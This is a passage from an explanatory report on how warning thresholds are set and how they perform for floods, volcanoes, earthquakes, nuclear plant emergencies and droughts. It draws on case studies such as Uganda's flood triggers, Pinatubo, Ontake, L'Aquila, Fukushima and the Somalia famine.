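Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues applied the method with the Uganda Red Cross in north-east Uganda (*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, 2016). The area had one river gauge with usable records and no local flood forecasts. Red Cross staff discussed what would happen if they acted successfully, failed to act before a flood, or acted in vain. They then said how many times out of ten they would accept acting in vain. About a quarter would not accept a single unnecessary evacuation, so the team dropped evacuation from the list of possible actions. For the three remaining actions, the staff agreed to accept acting in vain up to about 50 per cent of the time.

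| Action | Time to complete | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Give out jerry cans, soap and chlorine tablets | 4 days | 30 days |
| Dig drainage trenches around homes | 4 days | 90 days |
| Bag food and move it to high ground | 7 days | 30 days |

The last column gives the *action lifetime*, which is how long an action remains useful. Forecasters who predict a flood for Tuesday count it as an error if the water arrives the following Sunday, but a household can still use its chlorine tablets then. The method therefore counts a hit if a flood comes at any time during the action's lifetime. It also doesn't trigger the same action again until that lifetime has ended, so the Red Cross doesn't pay for new trenches while the old ones still work.

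The team then defined a flood as a river flow in the highest 5 per cent, after comparing a global river model's estimates for 2009 to 2014 with disaster records and newspaper reports. Flows passed that level in 2010, 2011 and 2012, when floods were reported, and stayed below it in 2013 and 2014, when none were. The model runs 51 versions of each forecast, and the share of runs that pass the danger level is used as the probability of a flood.

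The researchers had only 2,014 days of forecasts and gauge readings to compare, so a good record could easily have been luck. To test this, they resampled the data at random 10,000 times, in blocks of 60 days, and counted how often more than half of the actions would have been in vain.

| Act when the flood probability reaches | Chance that the system breaks the 50 per cent limit |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24% |
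| 50% | 19% |
| 70% | 18% |

Raising the trigger from 30 to 70 per cent reduced the risk of a false alarm by only six percentage points. A higher trigger would probably also miss more floods. The false alarm ratio doesn't count missed floods, so a system that acted only once in ten years, and happened to be right, would have a perfect score even if it missed every other flood.

The 50 per cent limit is the weakest part of the example. Under the cost-loss rule, it would suit an action that costs half of the loss it avoids, and soap and chlorine tablets probably cost much less than half of the loss from an outbreak of waterborne disease. The staff may have given great weight to the embarrassment of acting in vain. They may also have been unsure. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues point out that people asked for a probability often say 50 per cent when they don't know.

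The system triggered for the first time in November 2015. The Red Cross handed out purification tablets, soap, shovels and storage bags, and the region later reported flooding. One success is encouraging, but it isn't enough to establish whether the threshold is set at the right level.

It can take decades to find out whether a trigger saves money. *Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) simulated a one-in-five-year hazard in which a $200 action prevents a $1,000 loss. When the forecast caught 80 per cent of events and 40 per cent of its warnings were false, users who received one forecast a year needed about 20 years to be 95 per cent sure of having spent less than if they had never acted. When it caught 40 per cent of events and 60 per cent of its warnings were false, they needed at least 50 years. An agency could therefore cancel a trigger after a few early false alarms,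 even if it would have saved money in the long run. Feedback comes sooner with daily weather forecasts or hazards that strike often.

### Do people stop responding?

False alarms lead people to take unnecessary precautions. If each one also makes people less likely to respond to the next warning, the threshold should be higher. Forecasters have worried about this "cry wolf" effect for decades. Much of the research is on tornado warnings in the United States, about three in four of which are false alarms.

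*Cry Wolf Effect?*, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, compared a 2016 survey of about 4,000 adults in the south-eastern states with five years of warning records for their counties. On average, nearly 90 per cent of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false, and about 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. People's impressions of the local false alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action, but respondents who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who follow the warnings closely notice more of the false ones and also take more care.

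Other tornado research does find a false alarm effect. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of each event what they had done during the warning. They also found that residents didn't know their county's false alarm record, but the record did predict how people responded. An earlier analysis by the economists Simmons and Sutter found more tornado deaths and injuries in areas with higher false alarm ratios, after allowing for factors such as storm strength. Casualty figures don't depend on anyone's memory, but they can't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

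For other hazards, most of the evidence suggests that false alarms have little or no effect on how people respond to later warnings. Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes and floods that found no cry-wolf effect, and Ardid and colleagues note that people continue to evacuate for tsunami warnings despite many false alarms. But a resident of Carnation, a town with a history of false siren alarms, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. False alarms seem to reduce the public's response less than forecasters commonly think, but an agency would be unwise to assume they have no effect.

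False alarms may have more effect on staff who work with alarms every day. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites research showing that frequent false alarms can reduce operators' trust, slow their reactions and make them less likely to respond. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes less consistent results from driving simulators. Some studies found that false alarms reduced compliance with collision warnings, while others found similar compliance whatever the false alarm rate.

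The effect of false alarms seems stronger among operators than among the public, possibly because operators usually find out when an alarm was false, while officials don't tell residents that a tornado warning was false. Alarms that require a reassessment also go to staff, who may review the next one less carefully after several reviews in a row find nothing.

An agency can reduce the number of separate alerts without raising its threshold. At Whakaari, Ardid and colleagues kept each simulated alert in force until the score had stayed below the threshold for five days, so a score that repeatedly crossed the threshold produced one long alert instead of many short ones. Under this rule, alerts covered 7.2 per cent of days between 2015 and 2020, including the days before the fatal eruption of December 2019.

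### Where the rule breaks down

The cost-loss rule requires a probability, and estimating that probability requires a base rate. For many dangerous events, nobody knows the base rate to within a factor of ten. At the chemical plant, a different assumption about how often leaks occur can change the right response, even if the warning system stays the same.

| Assumed chance of a leak in a month | Chance of a leak after a warning | What the costs justify |
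|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | Neither a review nor a shutdown |
| 1% | 15% | A review, if it could lead to a shutdown |
| 5% | 49% | A shutdown, unless a quick review could rule out the danger |

Testing the sensors more thoroughly would not settle this, because the hit rate and the false-positive rate are the same in every row. Ardid and colleagues face a similar difficulty with volcanoes that have few recorded eruptions, where nobody can identify the best threshold in advance. They advise agencies to start with a threshold that would be worthwhile under a wide range of assumptions and adjust it as the record grows. Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues likewise want decision-makers to check that a threshold suits all the possible costs and losses of an action. The plant could apply this advice by reviewing after every warning, which would waste at most 1 unit per review if leaks turned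 out to be very rare.

The rule is less suited to irreversible losses, because it minimises the average cost over many occasions. Richardson notes that it assumes a user who cares only about that average. A company that a single leak would bankrupt could not earn the money back later, so it can assign the leak a higher cost than the repair bill. If it counts the leak as 150 units instead of 50, the threshold for a 20-unit shutdown drops from 40 to 13 per cent, and the original warning is enough to justify closing the plant.

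Treating the loss as infinite doesn't work, because the threshold then falls to zero and the faintest sign would justify any precaution, however expensive. But people are bound to dispute any finite value for lost lives. Ardid and colleagues cite official values of $2.7 million per life in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. Where deaths make up nearly all of the loss, replacing the first figure with the second would cut the evacuation threshold to less than a quarter of its original level, even if the evidence about the volcano stayed the same.

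The rule also assumes that the same person bears both C and L. Suppose the plant's owner would bear 10 units of the 50-unit loss and the neighbours the other 40. A shutdown costs the owner 20 units, so an owner who considers only the company's money would keep the plant open even if a leak were certain. The neighbours pay nothing for a shutdown, so they would want one at the slightest risk. The 40 per cent threshold comes from adding up everyone's costs, and neither side has a financial reason to choose it.

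In real warning systems, too, precautions and missed warnings harm different people. Tour operators lose income when Whakaari closes to visitors, but visitors and guides on the island die when it erupts without warning. In humanitarian work, donors pay for the precautions, while people in flooded villages suffer the losses. The official who decides may have different interests from both groups, because acting on a false alarm brings personal blame.

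Forecast-based financing deals with part of this by deciding funding and responsibility in advance. The German Red Cross set aside €100,000 for Uganda and €50,000 for Togo, accepting that some of it would be spent on floods that never came. Local staff don't have to find money when a forecast arrives, and a written procedure specifies who must act. If no flood comes, an official who followed the procedure can point to a rule that everyone had already accepted.

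## Why have some volcano and earthquake warnings worked and others failed?

Forecast-based financing works where people can compare past forecasts with past floods. Volcano observatories can rarely make a similar comparison, because many dangerous volcanoes have not erupted since anyone put instruments on them. Scientists therefore have to judge what the readings mean, and local officials then decide whether to move people. A warning can fail because the volcano shows no clear sign, because scientists demand too much evidence before raising the alert, because people misunderstand the message, or because nobody acts on it.

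### How observatories turn signs into alert levels

Rising magma cracks rock, pushes up the ground and releases gas, so observatories watch for swarms of small earthquakes, swelling ground and sulphur dioxide. Each sign is ambiguous. An ordinary fault can also produce a swarm, and groundwater can absorb sulphur dioxide before it reaches the surface, so a low gas reading does not rule out rising magma.

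Biggs, Ebmeier and colleagues (2014), in *Global link between deformation and volcanic eruption quantified by satellite imagery*, used 18 years of satellite radar records for 198 volcanoes to measure how well one of these signs, ground deformation, predicts eruptions.

| | Erupted | Did not erupt |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground moved** | 25 | 29 |
| **No movement seen** | 9 | 135 |

The ground moved at 74 per cent of the volcanoes that erupted and 18 per cent of those that didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 4. But at 12 of the 25 volcanoes that both moved and erupted, the movement didn't come before the eruption. When the researchers counted only movement that did, the share of volcanoes with movement that erupted fell from 46 to 31 per cent. These figures cover 18 years, so they don't give the chance of an eruption in the next fortnight. Steady ground is more reassuring, since 94 per cent of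 the volcanoes with no movement did not erupt, compared with 83 per cent of the whole group.

Warning signs don't always build up until a volcano erupts. *Deformation and seismicity decline before the 2021 Fagradalsfjall eruption* cites Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull, where earthquakes and ground movement slowed in March 2010 after months of unrest. The volcano then erupted with no immediate warning. Grabo found similar lulls before military attacks.

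Most observatories summarise their judgement as an alert level. The Philippine and American scientists who monitored Mount Pinatubo in 1991 wrote an alert scale for it during the crisis. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, reproduces the scale.

| Level | Signs | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Background activity | No eruption in the foreseeable future |
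| 1 | Low-level earthquakes or other unrest | No eruption imminent |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Could eventually lead to an eruption |
| 3 | High and increasing unrest, faster ground movement, more gas | Eruption possible within 2 weeks |
| 4 | Intense unrest, including continuous tremor or many low-frequency earthquakes | Eruption possible within 24 hours |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress |

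The thresholds contain no numbers, so somebody has to decide what "moderate" and "intense" mean. To avoid lowering the alert too soon during a lull, the scale required a wait of one week before going from Level 4 to 3, and 72 hours before going from 3 to 2.

The United States has used two parallel volcano alert scales since 2007. Pilots get a colour, from green through yellow and orange to red, and people on the ground get "normal", "advisory", "watch" or "warning". Neither scale gives a time window. *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness* (Cameron, Prejean and colleagues, 2018) describes how staff choose a level. One person on duty reviews satellite images, another reviews earthquake data, and a third puts the evidence together. The staff then discuss the level as a group, and the scientist-in-charge takes final responsibility. When an eruption seems imminent, duty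 staff can issue a warning themselves without waiting for a meeting.

### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

The Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz gave about a year of warning. Unrest began in late 1984, and a strong steam explosion on 11 September 1985 sent a mudflow down one of its valleys. In early October, scientists issued a hazard map showing the town of Armero in the path of future mudflows.

On the afternoon of 13 November the volcano began to erupt, and ash fell on Armero. Officials discussed the danger, but the town was not evacuated, and local radio told people to keep calm. Soon after 9 p.m. a larger eruption melted part of the summit ice, causing mudflows that took more than two hours to reach Armero. Higher ground was within walking distance of the town. About 23,000 people died, most of them in Armero.

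The warning sign was adequate and left enough time to act, but the communication and the response failed. Punongbayan and colleagues blame officials who misunderstood or disbelieved a sound scientific assessment and were slow to order precautions. Newhall (2021), in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn’t*, adds that volcanologists had relied on a flat map and one-way briefings, that neighbouring authorities communicated badly, and that nobody seems to have involved the clergy. An attack on Colombia's Supreme Court the week before the eruption had also distracted the national government.

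No one had decided in advance which warning sign would be enough to evacuate the town. Scientists could say that mudflows would probably follow an eruption, but not which day the volcano would erupt. Officials who wait for a date before ordering an evacuation are requiring a precision that volcanologists can seldom give.

### Pinatubo, 1991

Pinatubo, on the Philippine island of Luzon, had been quiet for about 500 years, and many people living nearby didn't believe it was a volcano. The first warning came in August 1990, after a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in the region, when a missionary named Sister Emma Fondevilla passed on villagers' reports of rumbling, cracked ground and a landslide. A team from PHIVOLCS, the Philippine volcano agency, attributed the landslide to aftershocks and rain, and the agency reassured local officials.

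Steam explosions began on 2 April 1991, and Sister Emma returned to PHIVOLCS the next day. The agency installed a seismograph, which recorded about 500 earthquakes. Its scientists could not tell whether magma was involved, but they recommended evacuating everyone within 10 kilometres. About 5,000 indigenous Aeta moved to camps, almost six weeks before the alert scale existed.

A team from the US Geological Survey (USGS) arrived later that month. On 13 May the scientists measured the volcano's gas from a helicopter and found about 500 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day, too much for ordinary fault movement to explain. They introduced the alert scale the same day and set it at Level 2. Over the next two weeks the gas increased tenfold. An overseas expert who had seen only the earthquake recordings advised that the swarm was "not very dangerous". The team set this advice aside because the gas measurements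 were independent evidence of danger.

The scientists also dated charcoal from old deposits and found that Pinatubo seemed to have erupted every 500 to 1,000 years, always violently. They didn't know whether an eruption was coming, but they could tell officials that it would almost certainly be large if it came. They issued a hazard map on 23 May and showed audiences, from villagers to President Aquino, a video of what hot ash flows and mudflows do to people and houses. The volcanologists Maurice and Katia Krafft had made the video in response to the Ruiz disaster.

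At the end of May the gas output fell sharply. The team suspected a temporary blockage rather than stalled magma, and kept preparing. PHIVOLCS raised the alert to Level 3 on 5 June. On 7 June, with a dome of lava growing on the volcano, it warned that a large eruption could happen within 24 hours, according to Live Science's *Pinatubo Flashback, June 8, 1991*. On 9 June the agency's director, Raymundo Punongbayan, declared Level 5. Some of his colleagues thought this was premature, and Newhall believes that Punongbayan could have lost his job if the volcano had stayed quiet. The Americans evacuated Clark Air Base on 10 June. Large explosions in clear weather on 12 June convinced most remaining sceptics, and the main eruption followed on 15 June, during a typhoon.

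More than 60,000 people had fled by then, according to Punongbayan and colleagues; USGS puts the number at more than 75,000. Estimates of lives saved vary more, because nobody can know how many people would have died without the warnings. USGS's *Evacuees seek refuge* gives more than 5,000, while Punongbayan and colleagues think over 20,000 people escaped certain death. Newhall counts about 400 deaths, most of them caused by roofs that collapsed under wet ash. The scientists had warned about this, but few people took it in.

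The Pinatubo warning succeeded at every step, but only narrowly. In a survey of 234 people described by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues in *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, 29 per cent first learned of the danger when they saw the explosions of 12 June. Many people, including the press, also misread Level 3, which meant that an eruption had become possible within two weeks, as a prediction that one would happen. Punongbayan and colleagues later wished they had worried less about overstating the hazard and more about speeding up evacuation plans.

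### Ontake, 2014

Ontake, a Japanese volcano popular with hikers, erupted just before noon on Saturday 27 September 2014. The Japan Meteorological Agency had it at Level 1 at the time, the lowest on its five-level volcano alert scale. The eruption was small and driven by steam, but many hikers were near the summit, and 63 people died.

The agency had counted 52 small earthquakes on 10 September and 85 the next day. Both counts were above 50 a day, one of its criteria for Level 2. The count then fell, and instruments showed no clear swelling of the ground. Takagi and Yamasato explain in *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities* that the agency did not raise the level because the signs were weaker than those before Ontake's previous eruption, in 2007. Unmistakable tremor began only about 11 minutes before the eruption, too late to clear the summit.

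The warning therefore failed mainly because the threshold for raising the alert was too high for a weak sign. Staff were comparing the mountain's activity with the signs before a single earlier eruption, but the next eruption may not give signs as strong. The official label for Level 1 at the time, "normal", made things worse. The agency has since replaced it with a reminder that the volcano is active.

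From 2016 the agency revised and published its criteria for every volcano on the scale, and staff now follow them strictly. Takagi and Yamasato illustrate the method with a volcano whose last three eruptions followed days with 60, 70 and 30 earthquakes. The agency would set the threshold for Level 2 at 30, the lowest of the three, even if the volcano had once had 40 earthquakes in a day without erupting. It accepts false alarms to avoid missing an eruption like any of those three. But about half of the volcanoes on the scale have no observed eruption on which to base criteria. For some of these the agency borrows criteria from a similar volcano, and two of them now rely on data from Ontake. For others it uses the most abnormal reading on record.

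A lower threshold could have been worthwhile at Ontake, because closing a footpath causes little disruption. Ardid and colleagues ran a forecasting model on Ontake's data from 2013 and 2014 and estimated that acting on its forecasts would have cut losses by about 90 per cent, with 40 false alarms. That estimate comes from one eruption and assumes that hikers would still have obeyed a closure after 40 false alarms.

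### L'Aquila, 2009

Earthquake forecasters have even less evidence to work with, because faults give no consistent sign before they break. Small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months before April 2009. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, alarmed people by predicting larger ones from measurements of radon gas. After a magnitude 4.1 shock on 30 March, the civil protection department arranged for its expert commission to meet in L'Aquila the next day.

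Before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview that scientists saw no danger and that the situation was favourable because the swarm was releasing energy. The physics doesn't support this, because each step of one in magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy. It would take roughly 2,000 shocks of magnitude 4.1 to release as much as one of magnitude 6.3. After several hours of noticeable shocks, an earthquake of that size struck at 3.32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Relatives later testified that some of the victims would once have spent such a night outdoors, but stayed in because of the official reassurance.

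The swarm didn't justify evacuating the town. If a damaging earthquake has a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening in an ordinary week, and swarms are 100 times as common before such earthquakes as at other times, a swarm would raise the chance to about 1 in 500. That likelihood ratio of 100 would be far better than the ratio of 4 for moving ground at volcanoes, but 499 evacuations in 500 would still be unnecessary. Under the cost-loss rule, the only precautions worth taking would be those that involve little expense or disruption, such as sleeping elsewhere after a strong shock if the house is weak.

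Earthquake prediction methods that are said to do better need a strict test. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) describes a test that plots the share of large earthquakes missed against the share of time and territory under alarm. A forecaster who keeps a region on alarm 40 per cent of the time should catch about 40 per cent of its earthquakes by luck. The same work finds that methods that flag some large earthquakes also raise many false alarms.

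The failure at L'Aquila was in what officials told the public. They said the earthquake swarm made people safer, which discouraged an easy precaution. They could truthfully have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but somewhat more likely than usual.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientific experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later. Only De Bernardinis, the official who had reassured the public, remained convicted, though scientists often describe the case as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake. Newhall worries that legal threats, along with the scorn of colleagues, may make volcanologists too cautious about issuing any warning.

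### How often do alert levels rise in time?

These four events are famous because of how they ended. *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting* lists Pinatubo and five other eruptions that observatories forecast successfully, and someone else could list six disasters. Neither list would show how often warnings work, and both would leave out unrest that ended without an eruption, which few people remember. In May 1991 the Pinatubo team knew that similar earthquakes had continued for years at three other large volcanic systems without an eruption, and it couldn't tell that pattern from one that leads to an eruption.

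A fair test has to include every eruption in a given place and period. Researchers have made at least three such counts.

| Count | Eruptions | Level raised beforehand | Alerts with no eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 countries, 1990–2013 | 194 | 38 (20%) | About a third of all alerts |
| Alaska, 1989–2017 | 53 | 9 (17%) | 23 |
| Japan, 2007–2025 | 24 | 14 (58%) | 45 |

The international count covers 60 volcanoes. In 75 cases the alert level never changed, and in 76 it rose only after the eruption had begun. Observatories raised the level and then lowered it too soon in only five cases, which suggests that most were too reluctant to raise it. Equipment also made a difference, with levels rising beforehand for 14 per cent of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby and 43 per cent at those with three or four.

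Cameron and colleagues found a similar pattern in Alaska. The observatory forecast 7 of the 21 eruptions at volcanoes with a working seismic network, but only 2 of the 32 at volcanoes without one. Among the monitored volcanoes, it forecast 6 of 10 larger eruptions and 1 of 11 smaller ones. It also forecast all four eruptions at monitored volcanoes that had been quiet for more than 15 years. When a volcano has been quiet for a long time, rising magma usually has to break through solid rock, which causes many earthquakes, while a volcano that erupts every few years may already have an open path to the surface.

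Takagi and Yamasato's count is the newest, with data to March 2025. It covers 69 periods of unrest, with 14 hits, 45 false alarms and 10 misses. The agency therefore warned before 14 of 24 eruptions (58 per cent), and 76 per cent of its warnings were false. Takagi and Yamasato divide the hits by all 69 cases to get a "threat score" of 20 per cent, which they call consistent with the international result. The two figures aren't comparable, because the international one is a share of eruptions and doesn't count false alarms. Japan's 58 per cent is the figure to compare with it, though even that comparison is rough because the Japanese count treats a whole period of unrest as one case.

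Warnings can also last so long that people learn little from them. At Ioyama, a crater in Japan's Kirishima mountains, the volcano was erupting under a warning on only 2 of the 1,006 days counted. Takagi (2025), in *Issue of volcanic warning, eruption occurrence and volcanic activity evaluation in Japan*, concludes that good warnings are both harder and more important at volcanoes that seldom erupt. The Alaskan results suggest they are easier at such volcanoes, but those results include only four eruptions after a long rest. An observatory with a 50% chance of getting each one right would get all four right one time in sixteen.

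The counts resolve much of the objection about famous cases. Pinatubo is a poor guide to eruptions in general, because most came without a timely alert. But it was a large eruption at a monitored volcano after a long rest, which is the kind observatories forecast best. Ontake was a small eruption with weak warning signs, the kind they usually miss, and it was deadly because of where people were standing. The counts can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, because nobody records all the unrest for which an observatory rightly left the alert level unchanged. They also measure whether an observatory raised the alert level, not whether people evacuated, so a repeat of the Armero disaster could count as a successful warning.

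Hindsight also affects the rules that agencies write after a miss. In August 2019 the Japanese volcano Asama erupted twice without its usual warning signs. The agency later found that one type of small earthquake had become rarer before each eruption and another more common, and it chose new thresholds by trial and error. These would have raised the alert level 75 hours before the first eruption, and would have covered the second only because the first alert was still in force. Because the thresholds were adjusted to fit these two eruptions, they may not catch the next one.

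The remedy is to record forecasts before anyone knows the result. The *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025) is doing this for an undersea volcano off Oregon, using a model that researchers had applied only to past data. The team timestamps each forecast and seals it so nobody can alter it. After the next eruption, they plan to publish every forecast, right or wrong.

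## Do triggers agreed in advance work better than judgement on the day?

At Nevado del Ruiz, nobody had decided in advance which warning sign would be enough to order the evacuation of Armero. Some organisations set such triggers years ahead. US nuclear plants must declare an emergency when their instruments reach certain readings, and some aid agencies release drought money when a forecast crosses a set level. Both practices became more widely used after emergencies in which the response came late.

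### Nuclear emergency action levels

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began to lose cooling water through a stuck valve. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. They declared an emergency almost three hours later, when the core was already badly damaged.

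The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first issued guidance on emergency action levels that year, according to its *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025). An emergency action level is a threshold, set for each plant, at which staff must declare a particular class of emergency. The NRC gave the accident as one of its reasons for rewriting its emergency planning rules.

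Three barriers keep radioactive material away from the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's coolant system and the containment building. The emergency class depends partly on how many of these barriers have failed or may fail. The table combines the duties in the NRC's *Emergency Classification* with the barrier counts in the industry's guidance, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012).

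| Class | Barriers | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | No count; often a forerunner of something worse | Operations staff get ready |
| Alert | Cladding or coolant system lost or threatened | Emergency staff stand by; outside authorities receive plant data |
| Site area emergency | Any two lost or threatened | Monitoring teams go out; evacuation staff take up their posts |
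| General emergency | Two lost, and the third lost or threatened | Planned measures to protect the public |

A plant can reach a general emergency with its containment intact. Once the core is badly damaged, engineers can't reliably predict whether the containment will hold, so the Nuclear Energy Institute doesn't consider an intact containment enough reason to stay at the lower class. Radiation can also set the class, whatever the state of the barriers. The thresholds for the top three classes are 1, 10 and 100 per cent of the dose at which federal guidelines call for protecting the public.

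Outside the barrier count, two separate readings that each require an alert still produce only an alert. This avoids some double counting of related warning signs, since one fault in a reactor may set off several alarms.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (2024) removed the summary of barrier counts from its latest edition because the industry no longer needed it, but kept the barrier thresholds. The NRC endorsed that edition in September 2025.

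Plant staff have 15 minutes to declare an emergency after receiving readings that show an action level has been passed. They must then be able to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. Staff still have to check that a reading is valid, for example by comparing it with a second instrument, but they can't let the check delay the declaration. If a threshold requires a condition to last 30 minutes, the emergency director should declare an emergency as soon as the condition seems likely to last that long. However, if a threshold depends on an analysis, such as a dose calculation, the 15 minutes start only when the result arrives.

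The system leaves more room to declare an emergency on judgement than to decide against declaring one. The emergency director can declare an emergency before any instrument reaches its threshold if a threshold is about to be reached or the situation fits the general definition of an emergency class. But once a reading passes a threshold, the director can't dismiss it as probably harmless. Staff must generally declare an emergency even if the event is over before they finish assessing it. The main exception is planned maintenance that goes as expected.

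This one-sided discretion makes sense if a late declaration usually does more harm than an unnecessary one. The difference in harm is smaller at the top of the scale, because an evacuation can itself injure people.

Real events have tested the lower emergency classes far more than the upper ones. In 2013, US nuclear plants declared 29 unusual events and three alerts but nothing more serious, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*. Plants therefore get regular practice at declaring minor emergencies, but they have very few real cases from which to judge whether the thresholds for a general emergency are right.

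### When the instruments fail

A fixed trigger depends on readings, which can be lost or wrong in a severe accident. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors lost cooling and their cores were damaged. The operators also lost most of their readings. That evening, workers restored a water gauge at one reactor, and it showed water above the top of the fuel. Later analysis found that the fuel was already uncovered, so anyone following a rule based on that gauge would have waited to act.

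The NRC's chairman made the opposite mistake about the pools that hold used fuel. On 16 March he told Congress that he believed one pool had no water left. All the pools kept enough water to protect the fuel, but nobody had a reliable gauge to check.

A year later, the NRC ordered US plants to install a main and a backup level gauge in every fuel pool, each with its own power supply. Staff must be able to reach the display after a severe accident. The Nuclear Energy Institute then added three action levels based on the new gauges.

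Its guidance also treats a missing reading as a possible sign of danger. If staff can't measure the water level in a shut-down reactor for 30 minutes, and a second sign suggests that the core is uncovered, they must declare a site area emergency. The second sign might be high radiation or an unexplained rise of water in the drainage sumps. At some reactors it can be erratic readings from the neutron detectors, which studies after Three Mile Island linked to an uncovered core. If there are also signs that the containment is threatened, staff must raise the class to a general emergency.

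Plants also have action levels for losing power, since that usually comes before the loss of cooling. A total loss of alternating current for more than 15 minutes while the reactor is hot is a site area emergency, even if all three barriers are intact. Thresholds must lie within the range that an instrument can measure accurately, because a needle stuck at the end of its scale could mean either an extreme condition or a broken gauge.

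### Somalia, 2011

The United Nations declared a famine in parts of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011. Famine monitors had been warning of a food crisis since August 2010, and their warnings became more urgent as two rainy seasons failed. Donors gave little extra money until the declaration, and then funds arrived quickly. A mortality study published in 2013 estimated that about 258,000 people died, roughly half of them children under five.

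The warnings came early enough to act on, but no rule required donors to respond. They could wait for more certainty after each warning, and they finally acted only after famine was declared. That declaration is a lagging indicator because it requires evidence that people are already dying in large numbers.

An automatic trigger would have solved only part of this problem. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had banned several aid agencies, while US counter-terrorism rules made donors wary of aid that might reach the group. Money released in late 2010 could have bought food and paid for cash transfers, but some of that aid would still have been hard to deliver.

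### Releasing money on a forecast

Aid agencies have since built many schemes for acting before the worst of a disaster. Wilkinson, Weingärtner and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than 25 of them in *Forecasting hazards, averting disasters* and found that they differ widely in how much they leave to judgement.

The Red Cross leaves as little as possible to judgement on the day. Under its written procedures, such as the one in Uganda, funding follows automatically once the forecast reaches the threshold. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) checks its forecast triggers against the situation on the ground before it acts. The Start Network, a group of aid charities, had no automatic trigger in its anticipation fund. Its members studied each alert and decided whether to pay, aiming to produce a funded plan within 72 hours.

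The Start Network's approach was too slow for Hurricane Irma in 2017. Discussions began a week before the storm reached land in the Caribbean, but uncertainty about where it would hit delayed action. The same uncertainty would have affected an automatic trigger, but its designers would have had to decide beforehand how likely a strike on each island must be to justify the cost.

Droughts allow more time, but their effects are harder to define. A region can have little rain and still get an adequate harvest, and a modest shortfall can cause hunger where food stocks are already low. In southern Madagascar, the government, FAO and the World Food Programme therefore based their trigger on how past droughts had affected people. PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action for drought in Southern Madagascar* describes how specialists compared past indicator readings with records of poor harvests, weak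 livestock and food shortages. The indicators include seasonal forecasts, rainfall, soil moisture, plant cover, food prices, local stocks and household diets.

A hypothetical district shows how this kind of calibration works:

| Past season | Drought score | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | Harvest failed; families sold livestock |
| B | 61% | Harvest failed |
| C | 57% | Poor harvest; food prices doubled |
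| D | 52% | Low rainfall but an adequate harvest |
| E | 38% | Normal season |

Thresholds of 50 and 55 per cent would both catch all three bad seasons, but the 50 per cent threshold would also release money in season D, a false alarm. However, the record covers only five seasons. Any threshold from 53 to 57 per cent fits them perfectly, and the next drought may not resemble any of them.

The real scheme uses a threshold of 55 per cent, calculated separately for each district. Three districts passed it in July 2023, when forecasts pointed to poor rains in the growing season starting in October. A working group confirmed the activation, so the final step wasn't fully automatic. From late 2023, families received warnings, cash and drought-tolerant farm supplies.

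Combined scores can give a false impression of precision. Wolski, Crespo and colleagues, in *On the quantitative limits for triggering drought anticipatory actions in Mindanao*, examined a 14-indicator FAO trigger in the southern Philippines. Each indicator is scored from 0 to 3, and the score is multiplied by a weight, such as 3 for rainfall and 1 for air temperature. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the response. Up to 32 per cent means continued monitoring, 33 to 50 per cent means an assessment, and anything higher means action.

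Several of the 14 indicators measure the same thing. Three, for example, are three-month rainfall forecasts from different agencies. Suppose a simpler score has three such forecasts, soil moisture and plant health, each with a weight of 3, and air temperature with a weight of 1. If all three forecasts predict severe drought and everything else is normal, the score is 27 out of 48, or 56 per cent, which is enough for action. With only one forecast on the list, the same conditions score 9 out of 30, or 30 per cent, and the agency would just keep watching. Agreement between forecasters should raise the score, but probably not by that much.

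Wolski and colleagues also found that each indicator's usefulness changes with the season and the lead time, but the FAO trigger gave each one the same weight all year. They want trigger designers to measure how well each indicator has predicted drought and report the results openly. The trigger also used only weather and environmental data, so, unlike Madagascar's, it couldn't respond to poverty or high food prices.

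### Basis risk

A trigger can work as designed and still fail the people it was meant to help. This mismatch between what a trigger does and what people need or expect is called *basis risk*. *Managing basis risks effectively* (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026) identifies two causes of it, based on a survey of 28 practitioners and interviews with six.

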